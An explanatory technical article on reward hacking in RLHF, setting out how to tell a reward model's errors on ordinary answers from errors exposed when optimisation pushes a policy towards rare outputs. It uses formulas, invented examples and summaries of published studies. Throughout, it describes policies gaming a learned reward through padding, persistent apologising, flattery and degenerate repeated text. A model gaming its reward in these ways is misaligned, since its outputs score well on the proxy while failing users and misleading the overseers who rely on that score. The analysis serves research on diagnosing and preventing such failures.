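# Telling reward-model error on the training distribution from exploitation under optimisation

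## What are the two failures, and why does it matter which one occurred?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to score any answer, and training then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, was a prominent early example.

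A reward model's score is only a proxy for quality, so a language model trained to raise it can end up with high scores and bad answers. This can happen in two ways. The reward model may already score the ordinary kinds of answers it was trained on inaccurately. Or it may score those fairly accurately, but training then moves the language model towards unusual answers, where the scores no longer track quality. The bad answers may look the same in both cases, and both are usually called reward hacking.

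Developers can do without a learned reward model where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic or code that has to pass tests. But these checkers do not measure helpfulness or tone, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats them as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement.

### From comparisons to scores

RLHF begins with a model that can already write acceptable answers, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on human demonstrations. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning the probability distribution over responses that it defines for each prompt. The starting policy, written π0, is the model before any optimisation against the reward model.

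*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected summaries of Reddit posts from sources including the current policy, the starting policy, the posters themselves and various baseline systems. Paid labellers then chose the better of two summaries of the same post, producing nearly 65,000 comparisons. Such labels are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

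The reward model is usually a language model in which a single number replaces the prediction of the next word. To fit it, researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability of preference. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2,

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

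loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. A lead of 2 for the right response costs 0.13; the same lead for the wrong one costs 2.13.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a raw score does not measure absolute quality. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Comparing scores across reward models therefore requires fixing the constant. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed to combine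 the scores of several reward models, so they added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Optimising against the scores

In reinforcement learning the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) raises the probability of responses that scored well. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

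R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)].

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm in this expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the starting policy,

KL(π ‖ π0) = E[log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the starting policy agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting policy seldom produced. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat. For a given β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The free constant C(x) cancels in the rescaling, so it does not affect this policy.

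A simpler method leaves the language model untouched. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected responses nevertheless follow a new distribution, and its KL divergence from the starting policy has a convenient estimate. Describe each response by the fraction u of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. A single draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is

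log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Much of the literature treats it as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when every response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to include a repeat. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one scored higher than the other. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring outcome with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

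### An ordinary misjudgement and a rare text

That two-outcome case also illustrates *in-distribution error*, the misranking of responses typical of the reward model's training data. Suppose that the starting policy pads half of its answers with needless sentences. Labellers who read quickly tend to mistake length for thoroughness, and the reward model has learned this preference and scores every padded answer above every plain one. Best-of-4 then returns a padded answer 15 times in 16. If the score depends solely on padding, the divergence from the starting policy is only 0.46 nats. The labellers saw many answers like these, so checking the reward model on ordinary answers before optimisation would have exposed the fault, provided that the checkers could recognise padding.

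Suppose the reward model scores one kind of response, a single reassuring sentence repeated down the page, 2 points above everything else. No labeller has ever judged such a response, and the starting policy produces one once in a million responses. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy still writes it only about 5 times in 100,000. At β = 0.2 it does so in about 2% of responses, and at β = 0.1 in 99.8%. The reward model is the same throughout and may rank ordinary answers without a mistake, but the responses it has to score have changed. *Optimisation-induced divergence* is growth in the gap between proxy and true reward caused by this shift. If it goes far enough, the true reward falls while the proxy reward still climbs, a stage that researchers call overoptimisation.

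The numbers in both examples are invented, and real cases are less tidy. Length bias, for example, appears in the literature as both kinds of failure. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This shows a bias towards length on fairly ordinary text, and the human judges in the test were not its source. So in-distribution error can come from faulty labels or from the reward model failing to learn what the labels contained.

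*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example of the other failure. If longer answers really are better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model can learn that longer is always better and be right about every answer of normal length. It goes wrong only once optimisation has made answers so long that more length no longer helps. A developer who sees a policy produce long, empty answers therefore can't yet tell which failure caused them.

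Selection also amplifies the effect of an in-distribution error. In the padding example, it raised the share of padded answers from 1/2 to 15/16. The fact that a fault became more common during training therefore doesn't show that training created it.

### Three distributions of responses

Formal accounts of reward hacking usually compare the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model was trained with the shifted distribution that the optimised policy produces. Liu and colleagues point out that good prediction on the first guarantees nothing about the second. Zhao defines a "reward-model generalization gap" between the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes strong optimisation as a push into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

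For diagnosis, this leaves out the starting policy's outputs, which lie between the responses in the training comparisons (the training distribution) and the optimised policy's outputs. KL divergence measures only the distance from the starting policy to the optimised one, not how far the starting policy's outputs already were from the training comparisons.

The distinction would hardly matter if the comparisons always came from the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues say the comparisons generally do not, and their own dialogue experiments are an example. The preference data, an existing public set, contained responses by a language model with 52 billion parameters, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the preferred responses before they optimised anything, which should have brought its style closer to the comparisons,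 but the labellers had still judged a different model's responses. Many developers who apply a public preference dataset to their own model are in this position.

A reward model can thus be off its training distribution even when the KL divergence is zero. Its mistakes there fit neither definition, because the responses are not typical of its training data and optimisation has not changed the policy. If someone labels only the optimised policy's outputs, finds the reward model unreliable on them and blames the optimisation, the cause may instead be a mismatch that was present from the start.

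It also weakens one argument for the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason holds only to the extent that the starting policy's outputs are themselves close to the training comparisons. In their project they were, at least partly, because the comparisons included summaries from that policy. When the comparisons come from elsewhere, the penalty keeps the policy near a starting point where the reward model may never have been accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore concluded that the penalty does not correct for this shift.

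### The gold reward model

Studying either failure requires the true reward, which in practice only people can supply, slowly and at some expense. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained for the InstructGPT project, as the true reward. They used this gold reward model in place of human labellers to compare pairs of the policy's responses to the same prompt, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, a tenth of which they set aside for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, and optimised policies against these proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change which responses it prefers, so they shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy's average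 zero.

The device gives the true reward of any response by running a model, which made it possible to track that reward far into optimisation, as it first rose and later fell. It also simplifies the situation by removing the noise of human labelling. The compared responses came from the policy itself, so the training distribution roughly matches the starting policy's outputs.

A gold-model experiment cannot show an error in the human labels. The gold model's scores define quality, so if its labellers favoured padding, the experiment counts padding as quality. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because a mismatch between labels and what people intend is a further source of overoptimisation that their setting does not cover. Stiennon and colleagues recount that an earlier project on learning from human feedback produced summaries that its labellers rated highly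 but its researchers rated fairly low. The labellers had favoured summaries that copied text from the source, so a gold model trained on their choices would also have scored those summaries highly.

A subtler problem arises when the stand-in and the proxy are trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones under test, and suspected that it might share their errors. As a check, they had a separate language model, not trained on those comparisons, pick the better response, and its choices revealed more reward hacking.

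### Different faults, different repairs

If the reward model already overrates padding among ordinary answers, the fix is to improve the comparisons or the model's fit to them, through better instructions for labellers, corrected labels, or a stronger reward model trained on the same data. Optimising less would only reduce the effect of the error. In the padding example, even best-of-2 returns a padded answer three times in four. If instead the scores fail only on text that no comparison covered, more labels on ordinary answers do little to help, however careful they are, because they add little information about the outputs the policy is moving towards. It is more useful to collect comparisons that include those outputs, or to stop the policy before it reaches them by using a higher β, fewer training steps or a smaller n.

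Both repairs take too much labour or computation to try on a guess. The training comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and reinforcement learning on their larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The most familiar warning sign is that the two reward curves drift apart, but *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that this is compatible both with failures that come from reinforcement learning and with failures that come from a weakness that was there before.

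*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, its rewards rose, and the training run collapsed. The remedy depends on which failure occurred. If the reward model overrated a single apology in an otherwise normal answer, the preference data is the place to look for the cause, and less optimisation would have produced a milder version of the same habit. If it overrated only answers made up almost entirely of apologies, the original comparisons may have been sound but lacked an example of such an answer losing.

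## Can the two errors be separated in principle?

No developer knows both the true reward of every response and the probability that each policy assigns to it. If an observer who did know these things would still have difficulty separating the two errors, better labels or larger samples will not remove that difficulty.

### The gap and its growth

Write the reward model's error on a response as

e(x, y) = proxy reward − true reward,

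and call the average error over a policy's own responses the gap of that policy:

g(π) = E_π[e].

Optimisation leaves the reward model alone, so the error on any given response stays the same throughout. What changes is how often the policy produces that response. Let w = π(y|x)/π0(y|x) be the factor by which optimisation has multiplied its probability. An average under π equals an average under π0 in which each response counts w times, so

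g(π) − g(π0) = E_π0[w·e] − E_π0[e] = E_π0[(w − 1)·e].

The new probabilities sum to one for every prompt, which means that w averages to 1 under π0. The last expression is therefore a covariance:

g(π) − g(π0) = Cov_π0(w, e).

With many prompts, one computes the covariance within each prompt and averages the results. The gap grows when the responses that became more common are ones the reward model overrates relative to other answers to the same prompt. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an identity of the same form for changes in a policy's behaviour and apply it to agreement with users' false beliefs.

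Growth of the gap does not prove that the policy has found unfamiliar outputs to exploit, because the covariance does not measure how unfamiliar a response is. A modest change in the frequency of an error found in half of all answers can produce the same covariance as an enormous change in the frequency of one found in a millionth of them. In the earlier padding example, best-of-4 raised the share of padded answers from 1/2 to 15/16. If the reward model overrates each padded answer by 1 point, the gap grows by 0.44, even though the labellers saw padded answers constantly.

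Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes reporting g(π) − g(π0) alongside the gap g(π), to distinguish initial miscalibration from its amplification. The term "amplification" fits because it covers both rare and common errors. Wahi also warns that a proxy can already have large errors near the starting policy, which optimisation exploits by concentrating probability on them.

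The growth is also limited as a measure because it depends on the units of the rewards. Suppose the proxy is twice the true reward. It ranks every pair of responses correctly, but e equals the true reward, so the gap widens with every real improvement in the policy. Wahi therefore defines the gap only for rewards on a declared common scale, and asks for the proxy and true rewards to be reported separately as well.

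The starting policy may also differ from the source of the comparisons. If μ is the distribution of the responses that the labellers judged, and the prompts are the same, then

g(π) = g(μ) + [g(π0) − g(μ)] + [g(π) − g(π0)].

The middle term is the effect of applying the reward model to a new language model before any optimisation. The examples below assume that the comparisons came from the starting policy, to keep the arithmetic short.

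### Why the starting gap does not measure in-distribution error

The starting gap g(π0) depends on the free offset in reward scores, so we cannot treat it as the in-distribution error and the gap's later growth as the damage done by optimisation. Adding 5 to every score of a perfect reward model makes its starting gap 5, although the model still ranks every pair correctly. Conversely, Gao and colleagues use a convention in which each model's scores average zero on the starting policy. This gives every proxy a starting gap of zero, including one that ranks responses at random.

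Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the offset, so e(x, y1) − e(x, y2) is meaningful even though e(x, y1) alone is not. The size of this difference still depends on the units of the two rewards. Units and offset don't affect whether the reward model ranks the better response first, so in-distribution error has to be measured from rankings of responses to the same prompt, using pairs typical of the training distribution.

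Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes g(π) and g(π0) equally, so the growth of the gap stays the same and passes the offset test. The two failures therefore need different measurements, a misranking rate for error on the training distribution and the gap's growth in points for exploitation. Because these have different units, subtracting one from the other can't show which failure is larger.

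### An example with both failures

Take a single prompt to which the starting policy gives answers of three kinds. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.29999 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploit | 0.00001 | −5 | 10 | 15 |

Padding is an in-distribution error by any standard. About 0.002% of randomly drawn answer pairs contain an exploit, whereas 42% contain a good answer and a padded one, and the reward model misranks all of the latter.

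Now let the policy be proportional to π0·exp(t·proxy). This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, so a larger t means stronger optimisation.

| t | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Growth of the gap | From padding | From exploits | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.23 | 1.08 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
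| 1.5 | 8.64 | −4.1 | 12.34 | −0.34 | 12.68 | 9.3 |

The run passes from the first failure to the second even though the reward model doesn't change. At t = 0.5 the proxy reward has risen, the true reward has fallen and the gap between them has grown, which is the usual sign of overoptimisation. Padding accounts for almost nine tenths of that growth. At t = 1 exploits make up only 6.4% of the answers but contribute 0.95 of the 1.08 growth in the gap, and padding contributes the other 0.13. By t = 1.5 exploits make up 85% of the answers and have replaced so many padded ones that padding's contribution is negative.

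These contributions are exact for each policy, but they can't be used to predict the effect of a repair. If the reward model scored padded answers correctly, at 0, and t stayed at 1, exploits would rise from 6.4% to 9.1% of the answers, because padded answers would make up a smaller share.

Which error appears also depends on the method of optimisation. Best-of-16 uses only the order of the scores, so it would select an exploit just as often if the exploit scored 1.6 instead of 10. It returns a padded answer 99.7% of the time and an exploit about once in 6,000 prompts, at a divergence of 1.2 nats. Exponential reweighting reaches a similar divergence at t = 1.1, where 14% of the answers are exploits. The same reward model and starting policy can therefore produce either failure at a similar KL divergence, and a diagnosis made with best-of-n may not hold for a policy trained by reinforcement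 learning.

Wahi separates the two kinds of defect in a calculation with five possible outputs. One proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, which have starting probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. The other gives a score of 0.9 to the most common output, which is worthless and has a starting probability of 50%. On the common scale stipulated in the example, the starting gaps between proxy and true reward are −0.008 and 0.442, and the largest possible gap is 0.9 for both proxies. Optimisation can therefore widen the gap by 0.91 in the rare case, but also by 0.46 in the common one, where it only makes the most common output more frequent.

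### Where does the training distribution end?

A natural proposal is to call an error optimisation-induced when it concerns responses outside the support of the training distribution, meaning responses that the distribution cannot produce. The exploit in the example is an awkward case for this proposal because the starting policy produces it.

For language models, almost nothing meets this criterion. A softmax output layer gives every possible next token a positive probability, and the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. As Wahi points out, a model with a fixed vocabulary and finite outputs therefore gives positive probability to every finite text that its decoding rules allow. A page of repeated reassurance and a page of random characters both lie within the support. Some developers cut off improbable tokens when they sample, which creates a real boundary, but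 changing the sampling setting moves this boundary without changing the reward model or its faults.

Full support does make it possible to retrain a reward model for the optimised policy without new labels, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They multiply the loss on each old comparison by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With unlimited comparisons, this gives the same loss as labels on the new policy's own responses. In their experiments on summarisation and chat, the corrected reward models led to better policies than standard RLHF did.

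A finite sample, however, may contain no exploits. If each response has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an exploit, the 20,000 responses in ten thousand comparisons would include 0.2 exploits on average, and there is an 82% chance that they would include none. Reweighting cannot recover information from a response that nobody labelled. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is also uninformative here, because it is proportional to the largest weight. At t = 1 the probability of an exploit has risen by a factor of 6,352, so a pair of exploits would have a weight of 40 million, and the bound would be more than a million times the largest possible loss on a comparison.

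This suggests a better criterion, which counts an error as optimisation-induced if the responses it affects were too rare to appear in the training sample. The criterion classifies padding and exploits as one would want, and it has practical meaning because a reward model cannot learn from examples missing from its training data. It has three problems.

Whether a fault counts as in-distribution depends on the size of the training sample. If an exploit appears once per 50,000 comparisons on average, a dataset needs about 150,000 comparisons for a 95% chance of including it. A million comparisons would include about 20 cases, and the same fault in the same kind of answer would then be in-distribution. This is acceptable if "unfamiliar" always means unfamiliar relative to a particular dataset. Some errors still fit both categories. An error found in one answer in 2,000 appears about ten times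 among 20,000 responses, so the reward model could have learned to avoid it, but the error hardly matters until optimisation makes it common.

The criterion also has to refer to kinds of response, since almost every long text is absent from the sample if compared word for word. Which kinds matter depends on what the reward model generalises from. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) makes this precise for reward models that are linear in a set of features, using the factor by which the squared error on one response can exceed the average squared error under the starting policy. If the reward model learns a separate score for each kind of answer, the factor for the exploit is 1/0.00001, or 100,000. If it scores answers in proportion to their length, and an exploit is 20 times as long as a typical answer, the factor is about 400 however rare the exploit is,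 because short answers then carry information about long ones. The guarantee requires the true reward to be linear in the same features. The length example of Gao and colleagues violates this condition, because extra length helps only up to a point.

A reward model can also learn the wrong score for an answer that appears in its training sample. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences are too complex for the reward model to represent exactly. Training then finds the best compromise for the starting policy's responses, which can mean losing accuracy on rare answers to gain a little on common ones. More data from the same source doesn't remove the error, because the compromise was already the best available for that source. A different compromise would be best for an optimised policy that produces the rare answers more often, so the policy's shift causes harm even though the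 sample contained those answers.

One can also try to separate the two errors without counting responses, using the formal definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and optimising the proxy must lower the true reward below the starting policy's. In the example above, padding makes the correlation almost −1, so the definition does not apply and the reward model is simply bad. With padding scored correctly, the correlation is 0.99 and the true reward still falls to 0.33 at t = 1, which counts as hacking.

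A small change upsets this apparent division. Suppose 40% of answers are poor, with true and proxy rewards of 0, and 30% are good, with both rewards at 1. The remaining 30% are mediocre but flattering, with a true reward of 0.2 and a proxy reward of 1.2. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.58. Strong optimisation produces only flattering answers and lowers the average true reward from 0.36 to 0.2. The definition classes this as reward hacking, although none of the answer types is rare. It covers harm from optimising a useful proxy, whether or not the proxy's errors were visible beforehand.

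Rarity in the sample is the most useful of these proposals, provided that the analyst names the dataset and the kind of response. It makes the distinction a matter of degree, but that hardly matters when padding appears in 30% of the sample and exploits in 0.001%.

### Small average error, large loss

Fluri and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low expected error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret, where regret is the true reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy available. If so, a developer cannot avoid the question just by making the reward model very accurate on the training distribution.

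In the example, correcting the score for padding but not for the exploit leaves an average absolute error of 0.00015 under the starting policy, on a scale where a good answer is worth 1. A policy that maximises the proxy without a penalty still produces only exploits and earns a true reward of −5, when 1 was available.

The result depends on whether the error bound is chosen before or after the response probabilities are fixed. If the list of possible responses is fixed first and each has a known minimum probability, a small enough average error does rule out large regret, because a large error on even the rarest response would push the average above the bound. With the starting probabilities of the example, an average absolute error below one millionth guarantees a regret below 0.1. For a language model, individual texts can have probabilities far below one in a billion, so the required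 error is too small for the guarantee to be of practical use.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related theorem with explicit conditions. They fix a prompt and a starting policy, and measure the reward model by its mean squared error ε² under that policy. They then ask how well any method can do if it samples from the starting policy and consults the reward model. The answer depends on the *coverage coefficient*, a quantity from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose a policy from data that somebody has already collected:

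C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)].

It equals 1 when the two policies agree and grows when π favours responses that π0 seldom produced. For any method and any attainable value C of at least 16, some combination of true reward and reward model has the stated error and leaves the method short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 400 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.25. The theorem proves only that bad cases exist, and ordinary reward models may not be among them.

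A second theorem in the same paper shows that, for suitable values of ε and n, the regret of best-of-n can grow at least as fast as √n·ε, up to logarithmic factors. The proof places the reward model's errors on low-probability responses, which are likely to appear in the sample only when n is large. This is a pure case of optimisation-induced divergence. Huang, Block and colleagues also observed the pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the accuracy of best-of-n rose with n and then fell.

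The coverage coefficient also gives an upper limit. The variance of w under the starting policy is C(π) − 1, and no covariance can exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Applied to the identity for the gap, this gives

|g(π) − g(π0)| ≤ √(C(π) − 1) · sd_π0(e),

where sd_π0(e) is the standard deviation of the error among the starting policy's responses to a prompt. The offset does not affect it. If the comparisons came from another distribution μ, the ratio should have μ in the denominator. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) cites a version for that case, which relates errors in reward differences under the new policy to errors in reward differences on the training data.

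In the example, C is 1.08 at t = 0.5 and about 404 at t = 1. Exploits alone give the error a standard deviation of 0.047, so by the bound they can widen the gap by at most 0.95 at t = 1, which is also how much they actually widen it. The theoretical worst case therefore describes well the effect of a rare, severe and highly rewarded error.

The bound can also be used in reverse, to infer how much error was present in the starting policy's answers from how much the gap has grown. At t = 0.5 the gap has grown by 0.094 and the coverage coefficient C is 1.08, so the error must have a standard deviation of at least 0.33 among those answers. Exploits alone would produce far less, so an observer can conclude that ordinary answers already contained a substantial error, without knowing what it was. At t = 1 the same calculation requires a standard deviation of only 0.054, which a rare error could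 almost produce by itself, so the test can no longer show whether there are common errors. Large growth therefore points to an in-distribution error only when the coverage coefficient is small, because either failure could explain it when the coefficient is large.

The test is usually uninformative for real training runs because the coverage coefficient is too large. The coefficient is always at least e^KL, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its starting point has a coefficient of 22,000 or more. The test is most informative early in training, or for best-of-n with a small n, where the coefficient cannot exceed n.

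A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small coefficient either. At t = 1 the divergence is only 0.52 nats. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The Importance of Online Data* that, within a divergence of κ, the probability of a response can rise by a factor of up to exp(κ/π(y|x)), where π(y|x) is its probability after optimisation. With a divergence of half a nat, a response can therefore become 22,000 times as likely and reach a final share of 5%. Wahi uses the KL divergence to bound the gap instead. If the errors all lie within a range M, the gap can grow by at most M·√(KL/2). For a range of 15, this limit is 7.7 at t = 1, about seven times the actual growth.

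If the errors are unbounded, even a tiny divergence from the starting policy may offer no protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a divergence close to zero, with no more true reward than the starting policy. Such a policy very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. If the proxy reward is light-tailed, limiting the divergence limits how far the average proxy reward can rise.

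Kwa and colleagues' measurements on existing reward models are mostly reassuring. The scores that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed. A sample of that size would contain only 0.16 of the invented exploits on average, so it is weak evidence about errors that rare. They therefore also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy using it in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting policy, and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A KL penalty would easily keep a policy from using that sequence, but the search could not rule out a more natural text with a similar score.

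A penalty based on coverage treats the two failures differently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes penalising the χ² divergence, which under their definition equals (C − 1)/2. They argue that this divergence measures how far the accuracy of a reward model trained under the starting policy transfers to another policy, and that the KL divergence does not. With this penalty alone, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by a factor that rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as with the KL penalty.

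In the example, optimisation with a χ² penalty at β = 1 raises the share of padded answers from 30% to 40%, about as much as with a KL penalty at the same β. Exploits rise from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000, compared with 6.4% under the KL penalty. The mean true reward is 0.59, compared with 0.23 under the KL penalty. Padding accounts for nearly all of the remaining growth in the gap.

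## What does accuracy on held-out comparisons establish?

The easiest check on a reward model is offline evaluation, which doesn't require a policy. Developers set aside part of the preference data, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it agrees with the labellers on the held-out comparisons. These come from the same source as the training comparisons, so they are the natural place to look for in-distribution error.

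### Accuracy, loss and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the labeller's preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Because pairwise accuracy measures ranking, it does not depend on the units or offset of the scores. Developers have to split the data by prompt, because otherwise the test set can include responses that the reward model was trained on.

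Validation loss is the training loss computed on the held-out pairs. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how far apart the two scores are as well as which is higher. Suppose a reward model scores the right response 0.85 higher in 70% of pairs and the wrong one 0.85 higher in the rest. Its loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. Multiplying the first model's scores by five leaves its accuracy at 70% but raises its loss to 1.29.

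A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts an 80% probability, labellers chose the favoured response about 80% of the time. The first version of this reward model predicts 70% and is right 70% of the time, but multiplying its scores by five raises the predicted probability to 98.6% without changing its accuracy. Best-of-n would select the same responses with either version. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, multiplying the scores by five has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by five, so the policy moves much further from its starting point.

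### How accurate could a reward model be?

An accuracy of 70% may be close to the best possible or far below it, because the labellers disagree with one another. For each pair, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks the more popular response, so that p is at least one half. No reward model can expect to predict a new rater's choice more often than p, and the ceiling on accuracy is therefore the average of p over the pairs. Two independent raters agree with probability p² + (1−p)². With q = 2p − 1 as the margin of popularity, this gives

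agreement A = (1 + E[q²])/2 and ceiling = (1 + E[q])/2.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, E[q] is at least E[q²] and at most its square root. It follows that

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For raters like them, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss, and 84% if all pairs are equally hard. A reward model with 70% accuracy would be between 3 and 14 points short of the ceiling. The same accuracy would be excellent if raters agreed only 60% of the time, because the ceiling could not exceed 72%, but poor if they agreed 90% of the time, because the ceiling would be at least 90%.

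Real comparisons probably fall between the two extremes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) uses a Bradley–Terry formula to imitate human annotators. The formula gives the right label 88% of the time when true rewards differ by 1 point, but only 60% of the time when they differ by 0.2 points, so disagreement is concentrated on near ties.

Collecting more labels per pair narrows the range of possible ceilings. With ten labels on each of a few hundred pairs, each label can be predicted from the majority of the other nine. If raters agree 73% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, this predicts 83% of labels correctly. If some pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin tosses, it predicts only 73% correctly. On average, this estimate never exceeds the ceiling, and it approaches it as the number of raters grows. Each label has to be left out of the majority that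 predicts it, because three coin tosses agree with their own majority 75% of the time, which would put the estimated ceiling well above the true 50%. The extra raters also need to come from the same pool, and have the same instructions, as those who labelled the held-out set.

Benchmarks can avoid most of this difficulty by using pairs with a checkable answer. *RewardBench* (2024), an early public test of reward models, includes pairs in which one response has a verifiable defect, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. The highest achievable accuracy on such pairs should be close to 100%.

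On ordinary preference data, the ceiling measures how predictable the raters' choices are, even if those choices are wrong. If all the raters mistake padding for thoroughness, they will all prefer padded answers, and a reward model that has learned the same mistake will score perfectly on those comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises this objection to a different test, in which people judge the outputs of an optimised policy. Human approval is both the training signal and the evaluation signal, so their failures are correlated. The objection applies equally to held-out comparisons.

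### What a good or bad result implies

Suppose a policy has begun to pad its answers, and its developers want to know whether the reward model already favoured padding. They collect the held-out pairs in which only one response is padded, and keep those where a careful check shows that the unpadded response is better. If the reward model misranks these pairs clearly more often than comparable pairs without padding, it has an in-distribution error. None of these responses came from the optimised policy, so optimisation cannot have caused the misranking.

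This does not show that the error caused the policy's failure. In the earlier example with good, padded and exploitative answers, padding was an in-distribution error throughout, but exploits caused most of the damage once optimisation was strong. The developers also have to check that the padding in the policy's answers resembles the padding in the test.

High average accuracy is only weak evidence that a reward model has no systematic faults. Suppose 2% of held-out pairs expose a particular fault, and the reward model gets all of them wrong but is right on 75% of the others. Its overall accuracy is then 73.5%. With 2,000 test pairs, the margin of sampling error is about 2 points, so overall accuracy can't reliably distinguish this model from one that is right on 75% of all pairs. Scoring the roughly 40 pairs that expose the fault separately would make it obvious, because the model would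 get 0 out of 40 right.

Held-out accuracy provides almost no evidence about a fault that is missing from the test set. A set of 2,000 pairs has about a 4% chance of including even one case of the invented exploit. Finding out whether accuracy falls on the optimised policy's outputs requires a separate measurement with new labels.

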